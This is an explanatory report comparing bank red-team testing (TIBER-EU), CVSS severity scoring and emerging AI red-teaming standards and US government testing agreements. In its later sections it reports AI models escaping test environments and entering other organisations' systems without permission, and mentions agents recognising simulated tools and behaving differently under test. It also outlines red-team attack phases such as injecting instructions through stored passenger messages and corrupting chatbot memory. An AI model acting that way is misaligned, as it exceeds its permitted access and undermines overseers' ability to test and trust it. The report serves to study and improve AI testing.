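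Some of these problems remain. The FSB's *Peer Review of the Netherlands* (2025), by an international board of financial authorities, suggests that participants may hold back information in larger groups. It also found that some firms were not ready even for Advanced Red Teaming, a lighter, modular version of the test. The results of that version are sensitive too. In December 2025, the word "findings" in its reporting template was changed to "observations" because "findings" had negative associations, according to DNB's *ART Test Summary* (2025).

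It is too early to say whether firms required to test will be as daring as those that volunteered. The regulation strongly encourages authorities to ensure that a test manager does not also supervise the firm during the test, but it does not require this.

The evidence that the tests make banks safer comes mostly from people who run them or take part. At the Eurofi seminar, an official said that Denmark's tests had improved technical, organisational and strategic resilience. None of these accounts compares tested banks with similar untested ones. The FSB reports that cyber-related losses at Dutch banks doubled between 2018 and 2020, while the programme was running. The threat was also growing, so the increase does not show that the tests failed. Other authorities evidently see value in the tests. In *Rob Wassink DNB on cyber testing*, an interview published by the Dutch insurers' association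 (Verbond van Verzekeraars), Wassink counted 16 European central banks with testing teams like DNB's.

The Dutch programme built trust between banks and officials, which Hielkema and Kleijmeer consider essential to its success. It provides no evidence about public trust, because customers do not see the results.

### How a software flaw gets its score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) measures how severe a known flaw is. FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains it, and the US National Vulnerability Database publishes scores for the flaws it lists. In version 3.1, an assessor answers eight questions about a flaw. Four concern how hard it is to exploit, and three concern the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The eighth, called Scope, is whether the damage extends beyond the component that contains the flaw. Each answer either has a fixed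 numerical value or changes the formula that combines the values.

Suppose the railway's website publishes passengers' reviews, and a flaw lets an attacker hide code in a review. The code runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page. The attack works over the internet (0.85), depends on no special conditions (0.77) and needs no account (0.85), but a victim has to open the page (0.62). The score for exploitability is

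8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835.

The attacker can read some data and change some data (0.22 each) but cannot take the site down (0). Together these give 1 − (0.78 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.392. The flaw is in the website but the code runs in the victim's browser, so the Scope is "changed". The formula for that case turns 0.392 into an impact score of 2.727 and raises the total by 8%:

1.08 × (2.727 + 2.835) = 6.007.

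CVSS always rounds up, so the flaw scores 6.1, which is in the "medium" band from 4.0 to 6.9.

An assessor could reasonably dispute two of these answers, and the score depends on both. Opening a web page may not seem like much of a contribution to an attack, and it is debatable whether the browser is a separate component.

| | Victim must take part | Victim need not take part |
|---|---|---|
| Scope unchanged | 5.4 (medium) | 6.5 (medium) |
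| Scope changed | 6.1 (medium) | 7.2 (high) |

### Same flaw, different scores

Such disputes are common in practice. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four flaws each. For a real flaw like the one in the railway example, 58% gave the official answer that the victim must take part. About 60% said that the Scope was unchanged, which is wrong according to the official examples, and one participant compared asking ten people about Scope to ten coin tosses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the assessors' agreement was about 0.02 on the first question and 0.04 on the second.

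Individual assessors were also inconsistent over time. Nine months later, 59 of them rescored two of the same flaws, and 68% changed their severity rating for at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed severity band.

The participants had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average, and those with more experience did no better at scoring. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. The study provides little evidence about formal training, since only about a dozen participants had taken FIRST's course on either of the two latest versions. An earlier study by Allodi and colleagues, which Wunder and colleagues cite, found that accuracy did improve with experience.

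These results probably overstate how much assessors disagree about an ordinary flaw. The researchers chose questions that experts had called troublesome, and participants worked from short descriptions. At work, an average of ten people take part in an assessment, and colleagues often review the scores. FIRST dropped the Scope question from version 4.0, released in late 2023. But the problem is older than version 3.1. In Holm and Afridi's 2015 study of version 2, 38% of assessments differed in severity from those in the national database.

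CVSS spread anyway because it is useful for more than measurement. At least three quarters of the participants in the 2023 study found it useful, although an overwhelming majority agreed that different people give different scores. An assessment typically takes five minutes, most people use a free online calculator, and customers ask for the score because they know it. Some participants valued CVSS mainly for explaining severity to customers. Another participant liked the questions but not the scoring. A shared list of questions makes assessors consider the same aspects of a flaw, and readers can compare the eight answers to see where two assessors differ.

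The score's popularity also encouraged people to use it for purposes it was not designed for. FIRST warns that CVSS measures severity and not risk, which also depends on factors such as the money or lives at stake. Yet 56% of participants used it in risk assessments. One participant thought a minor weakness scored too high and lowered the score by falsely entering that an attacker needed physical access. An AI severity score could likewise become an industry standard without being consistent or reliable.

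### What carries over to AI

The division of roles in TIBER-EU would suit AI red teaming well. Hielkema and Kleijmeer explain that the threat intelligence team is separate from the red team partly because a red team may favour methods it already knows. For the railway's chatbot, one company could study who might misuse it and which errors would hurt passengers, and another could carry out the attacks. Ash would then have to consider honest passengers, and Birch fraudsters.

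Leg-ups would also help. If the chatbot's message filter stopped every attack for two weeks, the railway could turn the filter off for the testers to find out whether the model behind it would reveal other people's bookings. The report would record that the filter had been turned off, so readers could tell which defences had worked.

In the governments' joint tests, some agents seemed to recognise that their tools were simulated. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently, as a forewarned security team would. Testing live systems addresses this problem. A red team could attack the railway's working chatbot without telling the staff who monitor it for abuse. This would put real passengers' data at risk, so the railway would need controls like those in banking, where the control team can halt the test at any time.

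To keep the details confidential, the developer could receive the full report, the authorities a sanitised summary, and others an attestation they can rely on. This would address Birch's concern that publishing the details would help fraudsters. Mutual recognition could save a developer from repeating the same test for every government, and governments would only have to agree on what a proper test involves, not on a common score. A buyer who saw only the attestation would not know which of two chatbots was safer, but would at least know how much time the testers had. Banks' testers get at least 12 weeks, compared with under three weeks for outside testers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

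### Where the analogy fails

A red team that captures a flag in a bank has shown that there is a way in, and the bank can close it. A railway that runs a chatbot also needs to know how often an attack works, because the chatbot's answers vary. TIBER-EU has no method for estimating this rate because it was not designed to. CVSS has no metric for it either. The closest is attack complexity, which can only be rated "low" or "high".

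Banks also have an easier time deciding what counts as a failure. The control team sets the flags in advance, and hardly anyone would argue that a stranger should be able to alter payments. A chatbot that leaks a booking has failed just as clearly, but people can disagree about whether an answer is offensive. Professionals using CVSS disagreed about technical questions even where official documents gave the answer, and no document can settle what is offensive in the same way. Before anyone relies on a severity scale for AI, its designers should have several assessors score the same failures twice, some months apart, and publish how often the ratings change.

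Repairs also differ. CVSS scores help a company decide which flaws to patch first, and a bank's remediation plan has a completion date for each fix. Many AI weaknesses have no known fix, so a developer could not honestly give a completion date for them. The railway's plan might consist mostly of limits on what the chatbot may do, and somebody would have to maintain those limits for as long as the weakness lasted.

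Finally, a TIBER-EU test would take over a year if it used all the time allowed for preparation and closure, and AI companies often replace their models sooner than that. The attestation might then describe a system no longer on sale. A standard for AI would need shorter tests, or a rule about which changes to a model or product require a new test. The Dutch modular version could be a starting point, because DNB lets each organisation adjust the scope and frequency of its tests.

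## What the written standards require and leave open

Suppose the railway has repaired its chatbot and wants to publish the result of a new red-team test. For two weeks Ash attacked the finished product, including its filter, with 200 goals such as winning an undeserved refund or seeing a stranger's booking. The team tried each goal up to ten times, stopping at the first success, and an AI judge counted 24 successes. The press office wants to announce that the chatbot resisted 88% of attacks. A manager would rather print that it resisted almost 99% of the individual tries. Both figures are correct, so the railway's lawyer asks whether a standard specifies which one to use.

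Seven texts from 2025 and 2026 bear on the question, though some of them hardly apply to red teaming.

### The US draft and the network's guidance

In January 2026 NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guideline on automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as a set of preliminary practices for voluntary use. The draft has sections on setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, on running the benchmarks, and on analysing and reporting the results, plus a glossary. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff, including those at companies that deploy AI, such as the railway.

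Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. Other governments were still citing the draft in July. By November the NIST centre behind it had turned to another subject, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a new draft until 22 February 2027. (SI stands for super intelligence.)

The January draft would help the railway only indirectly. According to its introduction, as quoted in a comment by Princeton University researchers, the draft "focuses on using these evaluations to measure model capabilities", although many of the practices also suit other properties such as robustness. A capability test measures how well a system can perform a task, whereas Ash wanted to know what an attacker could make the chatbot do against its instructions. NIST warns that automated benchmarks cannot meet every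 objective, and expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the network of government institutes that ran the joint tests, finished its own guidance in July 2026. Its *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators, which would include Ash, and builds openly on the NIST draft, so the two texts agree on a great deal, but not independently. The network's members had published a first list of shared principles in February, and NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the list reflected many of NIST's own efforts, including the draft.

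On its third page, the network's document puts "red-team testing" like Ash's out of scope, along with tests of safeguards in general, even automated ones such as a check of which requests a model refuses. It also excludes evaluations of AI agents, studies of how a model tends to behave, the design of new tests, and the interpretation of results. Nearly all of these exclusions apply to the railway's test, because it was adversarial, the chatbot uses tools, Ash wrote the goals, and the railway now wants to know what 12% means.

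The network began with automated tests because new evaluators will probably start with them, and it may cover the other areas later. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), agents will get particular attention in the next round. So far, ten governments have agreed on how to run a benchmark but not on how to run a red-team test.

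### Same scoring, different prompts

The network's guidance separates how outputs are scored from how testers obtain them, a distinction that is still useful to a red team. Outputs from every model should always be scored with the same criteria, written rules and judge. Whether prompts and settings should also be the same depends on the purpose of the test. A tester who wants to know how a particular prompt performs must hold it constant, but one who wants to know what a model is capable of may have to adapt the prompt, because results from a poorly suited prompt are weak evidence of what the model could do with a better one.

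Suppose the railway is choosing between two models for its chatbot and Ash attacks both. If Ash sends each model the same 200 messages, the railway learns which model resists those messages. This comparison may be unfair, because Ash may have developed the messages on one of the models. If Ash adapts its attacks to each model, the railway learns roughly what a determined fraudster could get out of either. That is closer to what the railway needs, but a team that spent a week on the first model and an afternoon on the second would make the second look safer. The network asks evaluators to record each change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect, so a careful reader could spot the imbalance afterwards. It does not tell them to give each model the same budget, which Nguyen and colleagues would require for attacks.

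Even when the scoring method is held constant, the same judge can make different errors on different models, as it did in the governments' Japanese test. The network tells evaluators to compare the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on a representative sample and to check the judge for bias. But a single sample that pooled both models would hide the difference in errors, so Ash would still need to check the judge separately on each model.

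Another rule carries over less well. The network says evaluators should adjust prompts and settings on different test items from those used for the published score, and it calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. If Ash followed this, it would tune its attacks on about 150 goals and report on the other 50. With six successes out of 50, the rate would still be 12%, but the 95% confidence interval would widen from about 8–17% to about 6–24%. The network calls these percentages only a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of each set matters more.

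Following the rule would also mean measuring the wrong thing for some attackers. A stalker who wants one woman's travel plans will keep rewording the request until it works on her booking, and doesn't care whether the wording works on anybody else's. For that threat, the right quantity to estimate is the success rate after tuning on the same goals that Ash reports. For a fraudster who posts a trick on a web forum, the rate on fresh goals is better. So the network had some reason to leave red teaming out, since rules that prevent errors in a capability test can cause errors in an adversarial one.

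### What to publish and what to keep back

The Canadian institute's advice fits the railway better. ISED, the Canadian government's innovation department, published it in the summer of 2026 as *What information should AI evaluators share?*, one of several posts by members of the network. The advice applies to all evaluators, including those who don't use automated tests. At a minimum, they should disclose the purpose of the test and the situations it applies to, the method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflict of interest.

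In its public summary, the railway might then say that it wanted to know whether fraudsters could obtain refunds or personal data, and that Ash attacked a named version of the chatbot in English with the filter on. It might explain that a goal counted as reached if the judge found a success within ten tries, that staff rechecked a sample of the verdicts, and how many mistakes they found. It would add that the railway paid Ash and had used Ash before. Once readers have these details, the choice between 88% and 99% matters much less. ISED specifically wants readers to know whether a result describes a single attempt or a user who asks the same thing in hundreds of ways.

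UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that the network's members had also agreed that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately. Suppose half of Ash's goals concerned refunds, with 22 successes, and half concerned other people's bookings, with two. The overall success rate of 12% would not describe either group. A reader who cares about privacy would want to see the 2% rate for bookings, and the finance department would want the 22% rate for refunds.

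ISED proposes that almost all evaluations report confidence intervals. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. This is good advice, but overlapping intervals don't always mean there is no difference. Two models that score 80 and 91 on separate sets of 100 questions have intervals of about 71–87% and 84–95%, which overlap, yet chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 3% of the time. These intervals also don't account for errors the judge makes in scoring answers.

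The Canadian advice favours openness by default, with exceptions for dangerous datasets, test items that could leak into training data, and attack methods. A full account of a jailbreak test would show attackers how to carry out the attack, so ISED would adjust the detail to the audience. The public gets enough to understand and assess the result. Trusted bodies such as governments can see more under suitable controls, and the developer may need everything to fix the flaws. Banks' testers already work in much the same way.

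If testers withheld the prompts used in a jailbreak test, outside critics could not check whether those prompts contain harmful requests. ISED suggests sharing how the testers built and validated a sensitive dataset, with made-up examples where possible. That helps, but readers would still have to trust the testers unless an independent body inspected the prompts.

UK AISI reports that participants at the network's December 2025 meeting in San Diego thought report templates could be useful but did not agree on how flexible they should be. ISED leans towards flexibility, arguing that rigid formats invite gaming and could limit innovation.

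### The ISO/IEC project

ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, the only one of the seven texts meant to be an international standard for red teaming, does not exist yet. It is the seventh part of a series on testing AI, and ISO/IEC intends it to apply to every type of AI system, whatever the technology. Its scope includes terms, planning, reporting, identifying risks and possible routes of attack, and fitting red teaming into a system's life from design to retirement. According to the scope, the document will give guidance, and its only recommendations will be about fitting red teaming into a system's life. A company could therefore follow the document loosely and still cite it.

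Part 2 of the series applies the existing ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 standards, which cover software testing in general, to AI systems, and part 7 is to align with the same standards "as appropriate". Part 8 will contain both requirements and guidance on the quality, including safety, of systems that take text and return text, like the railway's chatbot. ISO/IEC lists red teaming among the methods in part 8 and says that part 8 builds on "existing standards" such as part 7, but the catalogue lists both parts at the same early stage. If part 7 is late, part 8 will have to be delayed or include its own description of red teaming.

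A document of this kind starts as a proposal to a committee of national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' joint rulebook, two thirds of the participating members that vote must approve the project, and several of them must promise to supply experts. A working group then writes a draft (stage 20). For part 7, the committees on AI and software engineering share this group, as DIN's *Artificial intelligence* shows. The committee discusses the draft at stage 30, and a technical specification can be published once it passes another vote with the same two-thirds threshold. A full International Standard needs a further vote open to all national members. ISO uses technical specifications for subjects that are still developing, so the choice of this format for part 7 suggests that its drafters don't consider the field settled.

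Each country's standards body casts one vote. Companies have no vote, though their employees often sit in the working groups and on the national committees that decide how to vote. Civil society groups can join too, but few can pay someone to attend meetings for years. The process is formally as cross-sector as any in this field, but in practice it favours organisations with staff to spare.

Formal standards are also slow to develop. ISO says that a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, and that a technical specification may take less because it skips a vote. ISO/IEC registered part 7 on 15 April 2025 at stage 20.00, the start of drafting, and the ISO/IEC and DIN catalogues list no later stage. AI developers release new models much faster. According to NIST's news page, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59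 days later. At that pace, Z.ai would release about 18 models in the three years a standard usually takes.

Less formal bodies are quicker. The network finished its guidance about seven months after its San Diego meeting, and OWASP took less than four months to go from a public draft of its manual to version 1.0. NIST has tried to speed up the formal route by preparing "zero drafts", early texts that standards bodies can take over and develop. In 2025 it published an outline for a zero draft on AI testing, designed to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards.

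How much the delay matters depends on what the standard contains. A list of attacks from April 2025 would be nearly useless by now, but the distinction between success on one try and success within ten applies to GLM-5.3 as much as to Llama 2. Slow standards bodies could reasonably define terms and set reporting rules, and leave the attacks to people who can revise them every few months.

### OWASP's eight phases

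OWASP is trying to do the faster work of providing "a standardized methodology" for red teaming, including benchmarks and tools (*AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*). Its October 2026 manual is the most practical of the seven texts. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described its phases in July, when the draft came out for comment.

For the railway, Ash would begin with *planning*, which includes agreeing the objectives and the rules of engagement. In *reconnaissance* it would learn what it could from outside, perhaps guessing which model the chatbot uses from the way it refuses requests. In *attack surface mapping* it would list every point where somebody could reach or influence the system, and so notice that passengers' messages end up in the booking database, where the chatbot later reads them. Ash would carry out the attacks in the *exploitation* phase.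 In the *persistence* phase it would check whether a successful attack outlasts the conversation, for example by corrupting the chatbot's memory, and whether it enables actions the chatbot should never take. For the *impact assessment*, Ash would record how much data got out and rate the severity on a consistent scale. *Reporting* follows, and then *remediation*, in which each successful attack becomes an automatic test that the railway can rerun after every update.

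The last step would be particularly useful because it gives the railway the fixed set of attacks it needs to compare one year with the next. The persistence phase also covers lasting effects that a simple attack success rate does not capture, since an attack that corrupts the memory for all later passengers counts as a single success.

Other guides divide the work differently. Japan AISI's guide has testers attack with individual prompts, build full attack scenarios from what they learn, and then attack the whole system. It lists record keeping as a separate numbered step. The order is different, but a team that followed either guide would do most of what the other covers.

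The manual is also the only one of the texts that names metrics specifically for red teaming. NeuralTrust lists the attack success rate, recall (another name for the true positive rate), the false positive rate, and pass@k, which usually means the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. This list comes closest to answering the lawyer's question. The railway could print 12% as its pass@10 and add the rate for a single try. But the manual doesn't fix *k*, so a rival could follow it, print its pass@1 and look far safer.

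OWASP's contributors include companies that sell red teaming, and the manual's appendix features a jailbreak technique that NeuralTrust developed. Practitioners know which attacks work, so their help is valuable, but they also gain when a widely used manual presents their technique as an example to follow.

### A European standard and a European code

ETSI, a European standards organisation, published EN 304 223 in January 2026. The standard sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems and was developed from a UK government code of practice. Developers must test a system before releasing it, and the organisation that operates it must test it again before use, with the developer's support. Both should use independent testers with relevant skills, and developers should share their findings with operators.

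The last point could be more useful to the railway than any metric. If the company behind its language model had to hand over its test results, Ash could start from the known weaknesses instead of finding them again. But EN 304 223 does not specify how many attempts to make or how to count successes. Because it concerns security, a chatbot could meet every requirement in it and still invent refund rules for honest passengers.

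The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, sets the strictest requirements of these texts for the quality of evidence. Its safety chapter applies to developers of the most capable models, so it would bind the railway's supplier if the supplier signed it, but not the railway. Appendix 3 requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the network's guidance notes. A test has internal validity if its result is right for the conditions it was run in, so a test whose judge misses half the failures would not qualify. It has external validity if the result carries over to real conditions. Ash's test is more likely to meet this requirement than a test of the bare model, though two weeks of testing in English may not predict what happens when Polish passengers use the chatbot.

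Red-teaming results are hard to reproduce because experts improvise and a chatbot may answer the same message differently an hour later. Suppose each of Ash's 24 winning messages works one time in ten. A second team that replayed each message once would expect two or three successes, and might wrongly conclude that Ash had invented the rest. A sensible reading of reproducibility is that a team with the same time, access and rules should get the same rate, within its margin of error. That team would need Ash's full logs, including the failed attempts, which the network asks evaluators to keep for automated tests.

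Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The act is law and requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. No other text among the seven has comparable legal backing. The White House's tests of models' hacking abilities are also voluntary, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

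| Text | Written by | Binding? | Terms | Procedure | Metrics | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | US government institute | No | Glossary | For benchmarks | Left to the tester | Yes |
| Network guidance | Ten government bodies | No | Glossary | For automated tests, excluding red teaming | How to choose them | What to record |
| ISED advice | Canadian institute | No | No | No | No | Yes, by audience |
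| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 (in progress) | Experts from national standards bodies | No | Planned | Planned | Not in its scope | Planned |
| OWASP manual | Security community, including vendors | No | Uses existing lists of threats | Eight phases | Names several | Yes |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standards organisation | Only through a law or contract | For security | Requires tests but no set method | No | Findings go to operators |
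| EU code of practice | Independent experts, for the European Commission | On companies that sign | Validity and reproducibility | Sets quality demands | No | To the EU's AI Office |

### Where the texts collide

A company could follow most of these texts at once. Several call for it to set its objectives before testing and to record which version it tested, and the network and ISED both say people should check an automated judge. Ash's test would need only better records to comply.

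The texts conflict over secrecy. ISED would withhold from the public anything in a protocol or test set that could help an attacker. But OWASP's manual is free to download, and NeuralTrust says the appendix documents its jailbreak in use against leading models. The network asks evaluators to document any jailbreak attempts, with their methods and effects. ISED's division by audience resolves part of the conflict, since Ash can document everything and publish only some of it, but it cannot reconcile ISED with a public appendix. Security researchers have long argued that defenders need to see attacks to stop them. That argument is persuasive when a weakness can be fixed, but many weaknesses of AI models have no fix.

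Tests can also be comparable across organisations or tailored to one, and NIST has promoted both kinds. Its January draft is about consistent practice. In August it released another draft, NIST AI 200-2, with a four-stage method for organisations to develop their own assessments. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this method with reliance on "one-size-fits-all tests". The railway would learn more about its own chatbot from a tailored test, because no general benchmark contains its refund rules. But if a bus company also wrote its own test, nobody could compare the two results. The railway could get both benefits by adding a small common set of attacks to its own and reporting the results of each set separately.

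The texts also differ on what to test. Most of the network's guidance concerns models, and UK AISI says that evaluators have yet to settle on best practice for testing whole systems. Singapore's institute has since published advice on this. According to UK AISI, it covers realistic test environments and metrics for both the result and how the system reached it. Passengers will interact with the whole system, so the lack of settled practice for testing one is the gap that most affects the railway.

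### No pass mark

None of the seven texts sets an attack success rate above which a company must not release a product. The EU code has signatories define for themselves which risks are acceptable. OWASP's manual, as OWASP and NeuralTrust describe it, has metrics and a severity scale but no threshold. The texts also don't fix the choices a threshold would depend on, such as the number of tries, the skill of the attackers, the strictness of the judge, or the weight of a minor failure relative to a grave one.

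The standards leave the acceptable attack success rate open, partly on purpose. A rate of 5% might be tolerable for film spoilers but would be appalling for instructions to make a nerve agent. A universal figure would also be easy to game, because a company could reach it by hiring weaker testers.

Even a threshold for one kind of product would need a rule about uncertainty. Suppose regulators required railway chatbots to keep the attack success rate under 10% within ten tries. If only the measured rate counts, a chatbot tested on 200 goals passes with up to 19 successful attacks. If the top of the 95% confidence interval must be under 10%, it passes with at most 11. Ash, with 24, would fail under either rule, but a chatbot with 15 would pass only under the first. The stricter rule would give companies a reason to run larger tests, because more goals narrow the interval. Under the looser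 rule, a company could pass a small test by luck.

Until somebody sets a threshold, the railway has to choose its own, and it should do so before testing. In advice that UK AISI summarises, France's institute tells evaluators to decide beforehand which decision a test will inform and what results would change it. Before Ash starts, the railway could write down that it will accept a few undeserved refunds, because clerks can reverse them, but will postpone the relaunch if even one booking leaks. Ash's two leaks would then postpone it, regardless of which percentage the press office preferred.

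## Attempts by governments and AI companies to agree on testing

The railway can set a threshold for its own chatbot, but it has no say in how the language model's developer tests the model. Since 2023, governments have tried to agree on testing with developers directly, most actively in the United States, where most leading developers are headquartered. The resulting texts are short, and none describes a test that an outsider could repeat.

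### Promises and an order, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would red-team their models internally and externally before release. Eight more made similar promises in September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations covered the same issues, which no federal regulation has done. The promises did not specify how long a red team should work or who counted as external. The British government also relied on persuasion, encouraging developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted in November 2023, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*.

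President Biden's executive order of October 2023 legally required developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to report their red-team results to the government. It also directed NIST to write guidelines for the tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

Political change undid this attempt but did less damage to technical work. NIST released its draft on benchmark evaluations a year after the revocation, and the United States stayed in the network of government institutes that finished its guidance in July 2026. A standard that depends on a presidential order is easier to undo than one maintained by a technical body, but technical bodies cannot require anyone to test.

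### The June order and its hidden tests

About sixteen months later, the Trump administration returned to the subject with an executive order, signed on 2 June, that gives the government up to 30 days with a new model before release. Trump had been due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. TechTarget notes that the earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days.

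*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partner" receives the model. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order rules out interpreting these provisions as creating a mandatory licence or requiring approval before release.

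NIST, which the 2023 order put in charge of red-teaming guidelines, now only advises. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new route of attack, which helps explain why an intelligence agency leads.

The benchmark is also narrower than red teaming, because it measures only how well a model can hack. A model could cross the NSA's threshold and still be hard to misuse, or fall well below it and still leak every booking in the railway's database. The order does not specify what officials should test during the 30 days or what happens if they find something alarming.

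In August a White House official said the framework had met its deadline and talks on next steps were under way, Stanciuc reported. In September CBS News reported that the framework was still not public. Keeping the test items secret makes sense, because published hacking tasks would end up in training data and show adversaries what the NSA worries about. But a method can be public while the results stay secret, as with the TIBER-EU tests of banks. The American method is secret too, so other testers cannot adopt it.

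The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch its mistakes. It also points out that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, although partners get early access to the strongest models. It proposes that NIST publish these criteria and that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on the developers for money. But they work under contract to the defence department, to which the NSA belongs, so they would be much less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

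The framework may also be less voluntary than its name suggests. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. TechTarget expects that participation may be an unofficial requirement for businesses with government contracts. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" while describing the considerable machinery it sets up. A developer in this position lacks both the freedom of a truly voluntary scheme and the published rules and rights of appeal that usually come with a law.

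### Seventeen days without British testers

The UK AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). But it has no legal power to demand a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the justification: "Because they're American companies".

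This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The White House then reversed its position. By 11 October developers could again share unreleased models with Britain, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites the Telegraph.

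The interruption lasted 17 days, long enough for an entire outside test at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The same administration made the request and withdrew it, which shows that political change can disrupt testing even without an election. A British tester depends on both the company that owns the model and that company's government. European banking authorities have a legal basis for recognising one another's tests, but the US and UK governments have no comparable binding arrangement.

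### Six signatures

On 29 September, five days after the Politico report, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, nor did any Chinese or European developer. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the document has two pages, one of them for signatures.

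It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control. Internal controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep the model from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses them. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

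Part of the pressure came from accidents in testing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. A common rule for isolating models during tests would have served the companies' interests, but the accord contains only a general instruction that models should not hack.

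On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The US government now uses a different name for the field than ISO/IEC, the EU and the UK do, although shared terms should be the easiest part of a standard to agree on.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the agencies Trump named to deal with bad actors did not include the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, which may include breaking a public safety promise. Trump also said the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. They could hardly do so under the accord's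 terms, because each company's auditor reports to that company's board and rivals have no right to see the report.

The courts may supply some of the missing pressure. OpenAI faces a class action over its systems' breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic warned in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But lawsuits come after the harm, and a court deciding whether a company had tested properly would need some idea of what proper testing is.

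### An auditor by 31 December

The accord set no dates. In mid-October the administration's AI task force formally adopted its charter, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. In early December it agreed a timetable with the signatories, which the White House published on 3 December. The middle column below follows the account by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. (Stan lists SpaceX where the accord had xAI. Both are Elon Musk's companies.)

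| Deadline | Commitment | Left open by the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's qualifications, the scope, and when the work must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | Which controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | What they contain, and whether the companies' standards match |
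| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | What the committee should do if a company has fallen short |

The dates are progress, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. The largest gap is the lack of shared standards for the auditors to use. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules that other people wrote. The AI auditors will start work up to a month before the standards they might use are due, and each company will write its own standards.

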